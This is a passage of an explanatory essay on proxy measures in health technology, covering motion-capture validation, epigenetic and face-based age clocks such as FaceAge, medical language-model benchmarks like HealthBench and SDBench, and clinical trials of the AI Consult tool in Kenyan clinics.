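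Fall detection software is meant to recognize how older or unsteady people move before they fall. To avoid putting frail people at risk, researchers often train and test it on healthy actors who imitate an abnormal walk. The software could therefore get a perfect score by recognizing how actors pretend to be unsteady.

In *Markerless Motion Capture in Routine Clinical Upper Limb Assessments* (2026), Unger, Lambercy and colleagues tried to test both how accurately a system records movements and what those movements mean. They used three webcams to film 20 patients with stroke, Parkinson's disease or other neurological conditions during a standard arm test, in which a therapist scores each task from 0 (the patient cannot do any of it) to 3 (normal movement). A score of 2 means the patient completes the task slowly or with difficulty, and therapists often disagree about whether a movement deserves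 a 2 or a 3.

The researchers reasoned that valid measures of movement should clearly separate scores of 0 or 1 from scores of 2 or 3, but separate 2 from 3 less well, because that boundary is unreliable. They found this pattern, which is better evidence of validity than agreement with the therapists alone. However, a measure that could not detect small differences in movement would produce the same pattern. A case study partly answers this objection, because the patient's measurements kept improving after the score reached its maximum.

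The accuracy check in this study was weaker. The researchers projected the fitted skeleton back onto the video and measured how far it was, in pixels, from the joints the software had detected. The fit was similarly good for mildly and severely impaired patients, but the skeleton would still fit well if the software misplaced an elbow consistently in all three views. An earlier study had compared the method with marker-based motion capture in people with stroke, but this one did not measure errors in degrees.

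### A matrix of questions for developers

Sloane and colleagues propose that developers fill in a matrix of questions to uncover assumptions before a system is in use. The warehouse score can illustrate its seven headings:

- Goal: what problem is the system for? Here, it is preventing injuries from tiredness.
- Approach: does it use markers, wearable sensors or video, and why?
- Stage: does the new software locate joints, fit the skeleton or interpret the movement?
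- Capture, measurements and inference: what does it record, and what does it conclude from that? It records joint angles and infers fatigue.
- Data: whose movements did the developers use, and how did they collect them?
- Validation: what is the reference, and what justifies using it?
- Assumptions: what must be true for the system to work? In this case, tired workers must bend differently from rested ones.

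The fourth and seventh answers would make the weak link between angles and fatigue hard to overlook. But Sloane and colleagues do not report a trial of the matrix, so it is unknown whether developers who fill it in build better systems. The matrix also does not require developers to consult the people a system affects, as Sloane and colleagues acknowledge.

*The Measured Body* also suggests sending trucks with motion capture equipment around the United States to record volunteers with all kinds of bodies. This could fill many of the gaps in Human3.6M and CAESAR. But the equipment would still record bodies from the outside, so the new dataset would need some other check on where the volunteers' bones are.

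## Age in years as a proxy for how far a body has aged

Two people born on the same day can be in very different health at 70. Researchers often describe this as a difference in biological age, meaning how far a person's body has aged. This construct has no accepted reference measurement. Age in years, or chronological age, is in every medical record and almost always correct. Developers therefore train models to predict age in years from some feature of the body. If the predicted age is higher than the actual age, they take this as a sign that the person has aged faster than average.

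The best-known models, called epigenetic clocks, use DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that changes over a lifetime. Steve Horvath built one in 2013 from about 8,000 samples of 51 healthy tissues and cell types. According to *Epigenetic age prediction*, it uses 353 DNA sites and has a mean error of 3.6 years. Other models use chest X-rays, faces or brain scans. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* describes one that estimated age from brain volumes in 669 older Scots, with an average error of 4.2 years. For each year that a person's estimated brain age exceeded their actual age, the death rate was about 6% higher.

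### The error as the product

Let f be the predicted age, Y the actual age (the model's training label) and Y* the biological age. In the other cases, developers wanted f − Y to be as close to zero as possible. Here, the user receives f − Y as an estimate of Y* − Y. The estimate is exact only if f = Y*, so the model's prediction has to differ from the label by the right amount for each person.

If a model predicted everyone's age perfectly, the difference between predicted and actual age would be zero for both a chain smoker and a marathon runner, so it would contain no information about aging. Such a model would be ideal in forensic science, because investigators want to know how old an unidentified person is, as *Uncovering Forensic Evidence* explains. A doctor doesn't need a model for this, because they can look up the patient's date of birth.

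Real models also mispredict age for reasons unrelated to aging, such as a blurred photograph or too little training data. The label contains only age in years, so training cannot separate these errors from real differences between bodies.

A model that predicts actual age more accurately can be a worse measure of how far a body has aged. Suppose researchers have two DNA marks. The first changes steadily with time in everyone and gives a person's actual age with a typical random error of 2 years. The second gives biological age exactly, and biological age typically differs from actual age by 6 years. A model that used only the second mark would have a typical error of 6 years in predicting actual age, and it would predict 70 for a 60-year-old with the body of a 70-year-old. The most accurate model using both marks would give the first nine times as much weight as the second. Its typical error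 would fall to 1.9 years, but it would predict 61 for the same person on average, and only a tenth of the variance in the gap between predicted and actual age would come from differences in aging.

### Why young people look old and old people look young

When the inputs leave some doubt about a person's age, a model that minimizes its average error makes a cautious guess closer to the average age in its training data. Suppose that this average is 50 and that the model shrinks its predictions towards it by a fifth. A typical person of each age would get these results:

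| Actual age | Predicted age | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | +4 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 66 | −4 |

The 30-year-old's body appears 4 years older than it is and the 70-year-old's 4 years younger, although both are typical for their age. If researchers compared patients aged 70 with healthy people aged 50, the disease would seem to slow aging.

Researchers usually correct for this by fitting a line that gives the average predicted age at each actual age, then measuring how far each person's predicted age is above or below that line. In the example, the line is 10 + 0.8 × age. A 70-year-old with a predicted age of 69 has a raw difference of −1, but the line gives 66 at that age, so the corrected difference is +3. In a study of survival, researchers can get the same effect by including actual age in the statistical model.

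The correction depends on whose data the line is fitted to. If researchers fit it to cancer patients, the corrected differences average zero among those patients, so researchers can't tell from them whether the group as a whole has aged faster. The correction also doesn't help with a perfect model, since everyone would be exactly on the line.

### More accurate clocks and the link with death

In *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019) estimated that DNA methylation could account for nearly all the variation in people's ages, so a near-perfect clock is possible in principle. To test what happens as a clock improves, they trained clocks on sets of 335 to 12,710 samples, almost all of them blood. The clocks became more accurate as the training sets grew, and the best had a typical error of 2.04 years.

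The researchers applied the clocks to two groups of older Scots, 436 born in 1921 and 906 born in 1936, and checked who had died. The more training data a clock had, the weaker the statistical evidence that its corrected difference predicted death. The table compares two older clocks with the new ones trained on the most data. Each figure is a hazard ratio for a five-year difference, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. A ratio of 1.19 means a 19% higher death rate.

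| Clock | Born in 1921 | Born in 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Hannum (2013) | 1.12 (1.02–1.23) | 1.18 (1.02–1.37) |
| Horvath (2013) | 1.09 (1.00–1.20) | 1.19 (1.06–1.32) |
| New clock, elastic net | 1.08 (0.91–1.27) | 1.00 (0.79–1.28) |
| New clock, BLUP | 1.20 (0.99–1.46) | 1.25 (0.95–1.64) |

The two new clocks weight the DNA sites with different statistical methods, elastic net and BLUP. Neither had a significant link with death, but only the elastic net results suggest that the link had disappeared. The BLUP estimates of the link are at least as high as those of the older clocks, but less certain, partly because differences of five years had become uncommon. Among the people born in 1921, who were all about 79, the predicted ages had a standard deviation of 6.9 years with the Horvath clock and 3.3 with BLUP. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two groups may have been too few to detect a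 remaining link.

The older clocks' link with death may also have come partly from the mix of white blood cells in a person's blood rather than from aging. Different types of white blood cell have different methylation, and that mix is itself related to mortality. After the researchers adjusted for measured cell counts, none of the links remained significant by their strictest standard.

A 2024 study, *Quantifying the stochastic component of epigenetic aging*, suggests that an accurate clock may instead be measuring random changes in methylation. The study built artificial clocks in which methylation changed only at random over time. In immune cells, these reproduced about 90% of the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' clock and 75% of Horvath's. Random changes accumulate with time, much as the first mark does in the example above, and they need not affect health.

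Other researchers still treat better age prediction as progress towards measuring biological age. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* used police mugshots and found that adding a side view improved predictions of age. It concludes that two photographs "may provide a better tool for measuring biological age", but it leaves comparing this measure with other markers of aging to future work.

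### Clocks trained on illness and death

Several developers have changed the label. *Epigenetic age is associated with baseline and 3-year change in frailty* describes how they trained three of the newer clocks:

- PhenoAge predicts a score made up of nine blood measurements and age in years. The score had already been shown to predict death.
- GrimAge predicts the time until death. Its developers first trained models to estimate 12 substances in the blood and a person's lifetime smoking from DNA methylation, then combined these estimates.
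- Dunedin PoAm, the forerunner of DunedinPACE, predicts how much 18 health measurements changed in the same adults between the ages of 26 and 38. It therefore estimates a rate of decline, not an age.

A perfect version of any of these would still distinguish between people of the same age. Zhang and colleagues note that PhenoAge and GrimAge are more strongly linked to lifespan and mortality than the Horvath clock is.

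The new labels are also proxies. People die of accidents and lack of medical care, and a fall in fitness at 35 may come from a desk job. GrimAge includes an estimate of smoking, so a study that uses it to show that smoking speeds up aging partly assumes its conclusion. GrimAge also takes age in years as an input, according to *Characterization of DNA methylation clock algorithms applied to diverse tissue types*, so a high correlation between GrimAge and age is not evidence of a signal in the DNA.

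### FaceAge

Doctors have long judged patients partly by how old they look. A cancer specialist may decide against an intensive treatment because a patient seems too frail to survive it. In *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) tried to turn that impression into a number.

The researchers trained a neural network on 56,304 photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, many of them of actors, politicians and other well-known people. They focused on people aged 60 or older, the age range of most cancer patients. Nobody knew how healthy the people in the photographs were, so the researchers assumed that they were of average health for their age. The network's average error for people aged 60 or older was 4.09 years.

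The researchers then applied FaceAge to 6,196 cancer patients in Maastricht and Boston, using photographs that clinic staff had taken before radiotherapy. On average, FaceAge estimated that the patients were 4.79 years older than they were. The paper's abstract describes this as the difference from a group without cancer, but the results section compares the estimates with the patients' actual ages, which fits the other figures better. For presumed healthy people in a second public collection of photographs, the estimates were only 0.35 years too high on average.

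Patients who looked older also died sooner. Among the 4,906 patients in Maastricht, each extra decade of FaceAge was associated with a 15% higher death rate, after adjustment for actual age, sex and type of cancer. The increase was also 15% among 573 Boston patients with chest cancers, mostly of the lung, after adjustment for cancer stage, smoking and other factors. Among 717 patients with incurable cancer, it was 12%. At 15% per decade, a patient who looks five years older than they are has a death rate about 7% higher than one who looks their age.

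The researchers also asked eight doctors to predict which of 100 patients with incurable cancer would be alive after six months. The doctors' AUROC was 0.61 with only a photograph and 0.74 with the medical chart as well. When they also saw the output of a risk model that included FaceAge, their AUROC rose to 0.80. But the risk model also used the patient's diagnosis, hospital admissions and other clinical data, and it scored 0.81 by itself. The doctors may have gained mostly from a well-weighted summary of the chart. To find out how much the face contributed, the researchers would have had to show the doctors the output of the same model without FaceAge.

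Bontempi and colleagues replaced actual age with FaceAge in an existing risk score for patients near the end of life. The revised score separated patients somewhat better, with a median survival of 2.2 years in the lowest-risk group instead of 1.9.

### Cameras, famous faces and smoking

Bontempi and colleagues state their central assumption that the difference between predicted and actual age comes from aging and not from model error. The method works only if this is true, and several of their results give reason to doubt it.

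FaceAge also estimated the ages of 535 people who had come to the Boston clinic with benign tumors or an early, noninvasive breast condition. Its estimates exceeded their actual ages by a median of 3.41 years, about three quarters of the 4.55-year gap for the cancer patients, even though they did not have invasive cancer. These people may have been less healthy than average, but the estimates may also have been raised by the photographs, which were taken in a clinic without professional lighting, probably with less make-up than an actor wears.

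The choice of training faces could have the same effect. If 70-year-old actors look like ordinary 65-year-olds, a network trained on actors will overestimate the age of ordinary 70-year-olds. The researchers acknowledge that famous people may age differently, have cosmetic surgery or appear in retouched pictures, but consider this unlikely to matter much, partly because a large and varied dataset tends to average out such biases. A larger dataset reduces random errors, but not an error that is similar for most of the people in it.

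In *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied a newer version of the model to 38,211 radiotherapy patients in Boston and 4,892 in Maastricht. The median difference was 1.1 years in Boston and 4.4 in Maastricht. If it mainly reflected illness, one would expect it to be larger in Boston, where about a quarter of the patients had cancer that had spread, than in Maastricht, where none did. Cameras, lighting or differences between the two populations probably explain much of the gap.

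Smoking is another explanation for the link with death as well as the average. In Maastricht, current smokers looked 2.8 years older than other patients. Smoking damages the skin and also kills people, so a face model could predict death partly by recognizing smokers, whom a doctor can identify by asking. The Boston analysis adjusted for smoking, and the link remained. The larger Maastricht analysis did not adjust for it because only about a quarter of those patients had a recorded smoking history.

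FaceAge also failed a test of convergent validity. Doctors rate how well cancer patients manage daily activities, a measure called performance status, and patients whose bodies have aged more should tend to have worse ratings. Bontempi and colleagues found no significant relation between this rating and the FaceAge difference, although few patients had the worst ratings. They interpret this as a sign that FaceAge captures new biological information, which would explain why it improves predictions. But the result would be just as likely if the difference had little to do with frailty.

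The genetic evidence is weak too. In 146 lung cancer patients, FaceAge was associated with variants of one of 22 genes related to cell aging, while actual age was associated with none. The researchers used a lenient threshold, which allows about one in four such findings to be false, and they note that this gene is also involved in cancer. The comparison with actual age adds little, because inherited variants do not determine when someone is born.

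### From facial age to survival

Haugg and colleagues made the same change that produced GrimAge. They adapted a network trained on more than 40 million faces into two versions. FAHR-FaceAge predicts age. They trained the other, FAHR-FaceSurvival, on 34,389 photographs of cancer patients to predict how long each would live. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the work in October 2026.

They compared the models by the C-index, which is the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher score. As with the AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original FaceAge difference scored 0.52, the new age difference 0.57 and the survival model 0.72. The survival model has an advantage in this comparison because its score can reflect a patient's age, whereas the other two measures subtract actual age. But after adjustment for age, type of cancer and other factors, the quarter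 of patients with the highest survival-risk scores still had a death rate more than three times that of the lowest quarter. Rice (2026), in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death*, reports that 64 of the 122 patients with the highest scores died within 90 days, compared with 20 of the 975 with the lowest.

The new age model also predicted both age and death better than the old one, unlike the most accurate DNA clocks. The two findings are compatible because a face model that is typically off by five years still makes many random errors, and removing them can make the signs of aging clearer. The problem Zhang and colleagues found would arise only when a model became accurate enough to start removing those signs too.

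The survival model does not need the concept of biological age, but its usefulness depends on what doctors already know. Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph* that the study did not measure doctors' assessments of patients' general health. The model relies mainly on the area under the eyes and around the nose, where doctors have long recognized the look of a dying patient. In *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?*, Schwitzer (2026) quotes Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, who proposes making the best possible prediction from the information a clinician already has, then adding the face to see how much the prediction improves.

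Bober also reports that the age difference was not significantly associated with survival in Black patients after adjustment, although the survival score was. Only about 5% of the patients in the Boston test set were Black.

### Selfies, repeated photographs and lifestyle trials

The hospital group behind FaceAge has opened a website where anyone can upload a photograph and receive an estimate, as part of a research study. In Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026), Raymond Mak, one of the lead researchers, says the model was surprisingly consistent across changes in pose, lighting, facial expression and make-up. Bober says that smiling or different lighting changed the estimate by around two years on average, and by much more in some cases. Both can be right, because a smile could add two years to some people's estimates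 and subtract two from others', leaving the average across people the same even though each person's estimate changes.

Errors of that size matter most when researchers compare photographs of the same person. ecancer reports that in another 2026 study, the team calculated a "Face Aging Rate" from two photographs of each of 2,279 cancer patients, taken at different times during treatment. Patients whose faces aged faster had worse survival. Mak suggests that repeated photographs allow "near real-time tracking of an individual's health". The photographs may track health without measuring aging, because a patient who loses weight as a tumor grows will also look older a few months later.

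Descriptions for the public often leave out the uncertain steps. The Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM) Program's *FaceAge* page calls the people in the training data "healthy individuals", though the researchers had only presumed they were healthy. Gulf News' *FaceAge* said the tool could "reveal hidden cancer risks" from a selfie, but the researchers had tested it on people who already knew they had cancer, and had measured how long they lived.

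Lifestyle programs use DNA clocks too. *Epigenetic Age Feedback as a Catalyst for Sustained Lifestyle Change*, a 2026 study of using people's epigenetic age to motivate them, also compared 14 clocks on the same 140 samples. The average difference from actual age ranged from 3.6 years to more than 40, depending on the clock. Some of the clocks were not designed to match actual age, so a large difference is not always an error. But most clocks gave the participants ages below their actual ones and three gave higher ages, so the choice of clock could determine whether a participant received praise or a warning.

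Researchers also use clocks to judge whether a program has worked. *Tissue‐specific methylomic responses to a lifestyle intervention in older adults* applied three clocks before and after a 13-week program. The average age estimated by each clock fell, by between 12.5 and 22.3 weeks, although the participants were 13 weeks older. The study argues from this that accurate clocks still capture more than the passage of time. That would count against the strongest reading of Zhang and colleagues' results, but the largest and smallest falls were not statistically significant.

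A person who uploads a selfie has no group average to rely on. On a public set of photographs of presumed healthy people, the newer face model was off by 5.1 years on average. A healthy 50-year-old could easily get a result of 55 and would have no way to tell whether the extra five years came from their body, the lighting or the model.

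## Exam questions and simulated cases as proxies for helping patients

Most of the systems described so far learned from a label that stood in for the goal, but chatbots such as ChatGPT have no such label for medicine. They run on large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Developers then test the models' medical ability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark is a proxy for the goal of better care for patients, and developers usually score something easier to measure, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right.

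Tests differ in how much of a real medical visit they include:

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Choose an answer from a list | Finding the facts, explaining the answer |
| Graded conversations | Write a reply | Whether anyone understands the reply and acts on it |
| Simulated cases | Ask questions, request tests, name a disease | Real patients, treatment |
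| People with invented symptoms | Get the facts from a person and advise them | Real illness, treatment |
| Reviews of real visits | Advise a clinician during the visit | Whether the patient recovers |
| Patients' outcomes | The same | Benefits that are too rare or too late for a trial to detect |

### From exam questions to graded conversations

A typical question from a medical licensing exam describes a patient in a paragraph and offers several diagnoses or treatments. The question writer has already supplied the findings from the interview and examination, picked out the important facts and narrowed down the answers. Doctors need to do this work themselves, but an exam board can partly assume that candidates have these skills because they have also trained with patients. A language model has not trained with patients, so a high score is weaker evidence that it has these skills.

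In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests open-ended answers instead. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. Arora and colleagues, who developed it, worked with 262 doctors to write 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Another language model, GPT-4.1, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score for a conversation is

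score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

and the benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

Suppose a user writes that their father has been sweating and has had chest pain for half an hour. The criteria might be:

- tells the user to call an ambulance now (10 points)
- explains that this could be a heart attack (5 points)
- uses plain language (3 points)
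- recommends a prescription drug (−6 points)

The positive points add up to 18. One answer tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance, but also recommends a prescription drug. It scores (10 + 3 − 6) / 18, or 39%. Another answer explains in plain language that this could be a heart attack and suggests seeing a doctor in the morning. It scores (5 + 3) / 18, or 44%, although following it could be fatal. A penalty for advising delay would correct the ranking, but the doctors would have to think of including one.

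A high score on HealthBench shows that a model's answers usually contain what the doctors wanted, as judged by GPT-4.1. Writing these answers is closer to giving medical advice than answering multiple-choice questions is, because the model has to select what to mention. But the earlier messages in each conversation are already written, so the model doesn't have to draw out the facts over several turns, and nobody has to decide what to do after reading the answer. When OpenAI released the benchmark, its model o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%, but this doesn't mean that o3 would help twice as many patients.

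### Microsoft's simulated cases

Simulated cases test whether a system can find out the facts for itself. In Microsoft's benchmark, SDBench, a doctor or an AI system can ask a question, request a test or give a diagnosis (King and Nori, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, 2025). A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals each fact only on request, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

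Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model play a panel of doctors. One role keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory and a fourth watches the cost. The Decoder describes a case from the 2025 version in which a language model without the panel suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 worth of tests and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO spent $795, asked about exposure to poisons and found that the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer. An exam question would probably have mentioned the hand sanitizer in the patient description.

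*Science* published the latest results for MAI-DxO on October 22, 2026, and Microsoft announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A cheaper version still scored 81% on the hard cases. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that much of the improvement came from better underlying models and that the panel increased it further.

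These results address two objections to the 2025 study. The first, raised in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, was that the doctors had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult. References helped the doctors in the new study, but they still performed far worse than MAI-DxO. The second was that the 2025 study used only rare and difficult cases. In the new study, MAI-DxO also had a large advantage on common ones.

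The comparison still leaves out specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that MAI-DxO would outperform a large hospital. It is more relevant to a clinic where a generalist has nobody to ask.

In the simulation, a system has to decide what to ask, which tests are worth their cost and when there is enough evidence for a diagnosis, all of which are central to a doctor's work. It doesn't have to examine a patient, choose a treatment, persuade the patient to follow it or notice later that the treatment has failed. The Gatekeeper also answers from a complete case file, whereas a real patient might be too embarrassed to admit drinking hand sanitizer or too confused to remember it.

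Another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model's diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Real records are messier than exam questions, but hospital staff had already questioned and examined these patients. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO while physicians independently evaluate the same patients.

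### Members of the public using a chatbot

People who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot have to choose which facts to mention without a doctor's help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

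The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. All participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with what the models mentioned when they talked to participants.

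| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the best course of action when given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in somewhat under half of cases. Participants chose the best course of action about 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and the groups did not differ significantly.

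Communication between participants and models failed in both directions. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average, but in conversation with participants they did so only 69% of the time. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and in nine of those the participant never added any more. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made the model less likely to suggest other causes.

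The share fell even more between the model's answer and the participant's decision, from 69% to less than 34.5%. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so their choices were hardly better than random picks from the suggestions. The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

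This study also uses proxies. Its participants were healthy, and a person in real pain might try harder to describe it or be too frightened to think clearly. Naming the condition also matters less than going to the right place for help. The models made no detectable difference on that measure, a less damaging result than the one for naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular benchmark of licensing-exam questions. The models usually scored at least 60%, the approximate pass mark. But for several scenarios, the models scored over 80% on the related questions while the people using them scored under 20% on the scenario itself.

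Simulated patients predicted people's results no better. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition in 61% of them and chose the best course of action in 57%. Both rates were higher than people's. The simulated patients also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose correctly or none did.

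Simulated patients and real people named the right conditions in different scenarios, but with only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate relationship between their results. The study also compared only three models, far too few to show whether exam scores identify the model that helps people most.

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and newer models are much better at diagnosis. More medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models tested already recognized nearly all the conditions when given the facts. A newer model could still help people more if it asked about missing symptoms and made clear which possibility was most urgent. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with people to find out, because the exam questions and simulated patients did not reveal the problem the first time.

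### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends what the clinician types to GPT-4o during the visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice. A red one opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still makes all the decisions.

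In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. 108 doctors reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

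Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this question.

The published reductions imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of the patients who answered still felt unwell. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and some errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, may do the patient no noticeable harm. Preventing such errors can be worthwhile, but it won't make many more patients feel better within eight days.

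The reviewers also saw only the notes. If a clinician asked about a symptom but didn't write down the answer, the reviewers could count it as an error. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in taking histories and examining patients, where reviewers could easily mistake missing notes for missing care. Clinicians using the tool may therefore have recorded more of the care they gave, which would make the tool look better than it was.

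Korom and colleagues repeated the review with language models as graders so they could include every visit. GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors' ratings slightly more often than a second doctor did, but it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the doctors' 12.7%. The researchers suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason. A language model had also been judging the clinicians' notes during the visits, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model would approve of. HealthBench also uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, and this result shows that a grader can agree well with doctors on individual cases and still exaggerate the difference between two groups.

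Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they felt they needed. A tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

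### A trial that measured treatment failure

A second study at Penda used patients' outcomes as its main measure. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the study, described it as one of the first randomized trials in the world to test whether generative AI improves those outcomes. Before the results were known, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that they wanted to find out whether the tool reduced treatment failures, unresolved symptoms, emergency admissions and deaths.

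Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not establish a benefit. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

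As in the first study, reviewers preferred the work of clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers considered the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the researchers also checked specific decisions and found little improvement. Clinicians correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for 42% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 46% in the control group. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

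One explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Another is that care improved, but the study had too few patients to detect the improvement within two weeks. The checks on antibiotics and diagnoses favor the first explanation, although some involved only a few hundred patients. The adjusted estimate for treatment failure favors the second. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5%.

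Even treatment failure within 14 days is a proxy for a patient's health. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who, after a prompt from AI Consult, listened to an infant's heart and heard a sign of a defect. A specialist confirmed it and prescribed medicine. The clinician said that without the tool, the child would have gone home. Finding the defect could matter a great deal to the child, but if it caused no trouble for two weeks, a trial like this one would have counted the visit as a success whether or not the clinician had found it.

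Deaths and hospital stays are less ambiguous, but only 31 patients in the trial had either, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest difference in such rare events could require more than 100,000 patients.

### What a cheap test has to predict

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that a medical benchmark measures what they say it does. They compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps. On this view, a high exam score cannot support a claim that a model reasons like a doctor until someone has shown that such scores correlate with good performance on clinical tasks.

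Researchers cannot run a trial for every model. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025 and its results appeared a year later, by which time GPT-4o was long out of date. Researchers need quicker tests to decide which tools are worth a trial and to avoid exposing patients to dangerous ones. For example, before Penda expanded an early version of AI Consult, its staff reviewed the tool's advice in 100 randomly selected visits and found none of it unsafe.

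This is a good argument for cheap tests, but it doesn't make their scores evidence of benefit. Useful tools should rarely fail a benchmark used to choose what to try next, and useless tools should rarely pass one used to claim that a tool helps patients. Bean and colleagues' results show that exam questions don't meet the second standard, because models with passing scores gave the public no measurable help. It is uncertain whether HealthBench meets the first, because GPT-4o scored only 32% on it, yet reviewers in Kenya found fewer errors when clinicians used that model.

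No test of the model alone can cover how people use it. In the first month of Penda's 2025 study, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Staff watched clinicians at work and found that slow software delivered the advice too late. They made it faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the following weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. The clinics used GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark scores would have been the same in both periods.

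Testing a chatbot with people costs much less than a clinical trial. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total.

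## How a bad proxy can be found and replaced

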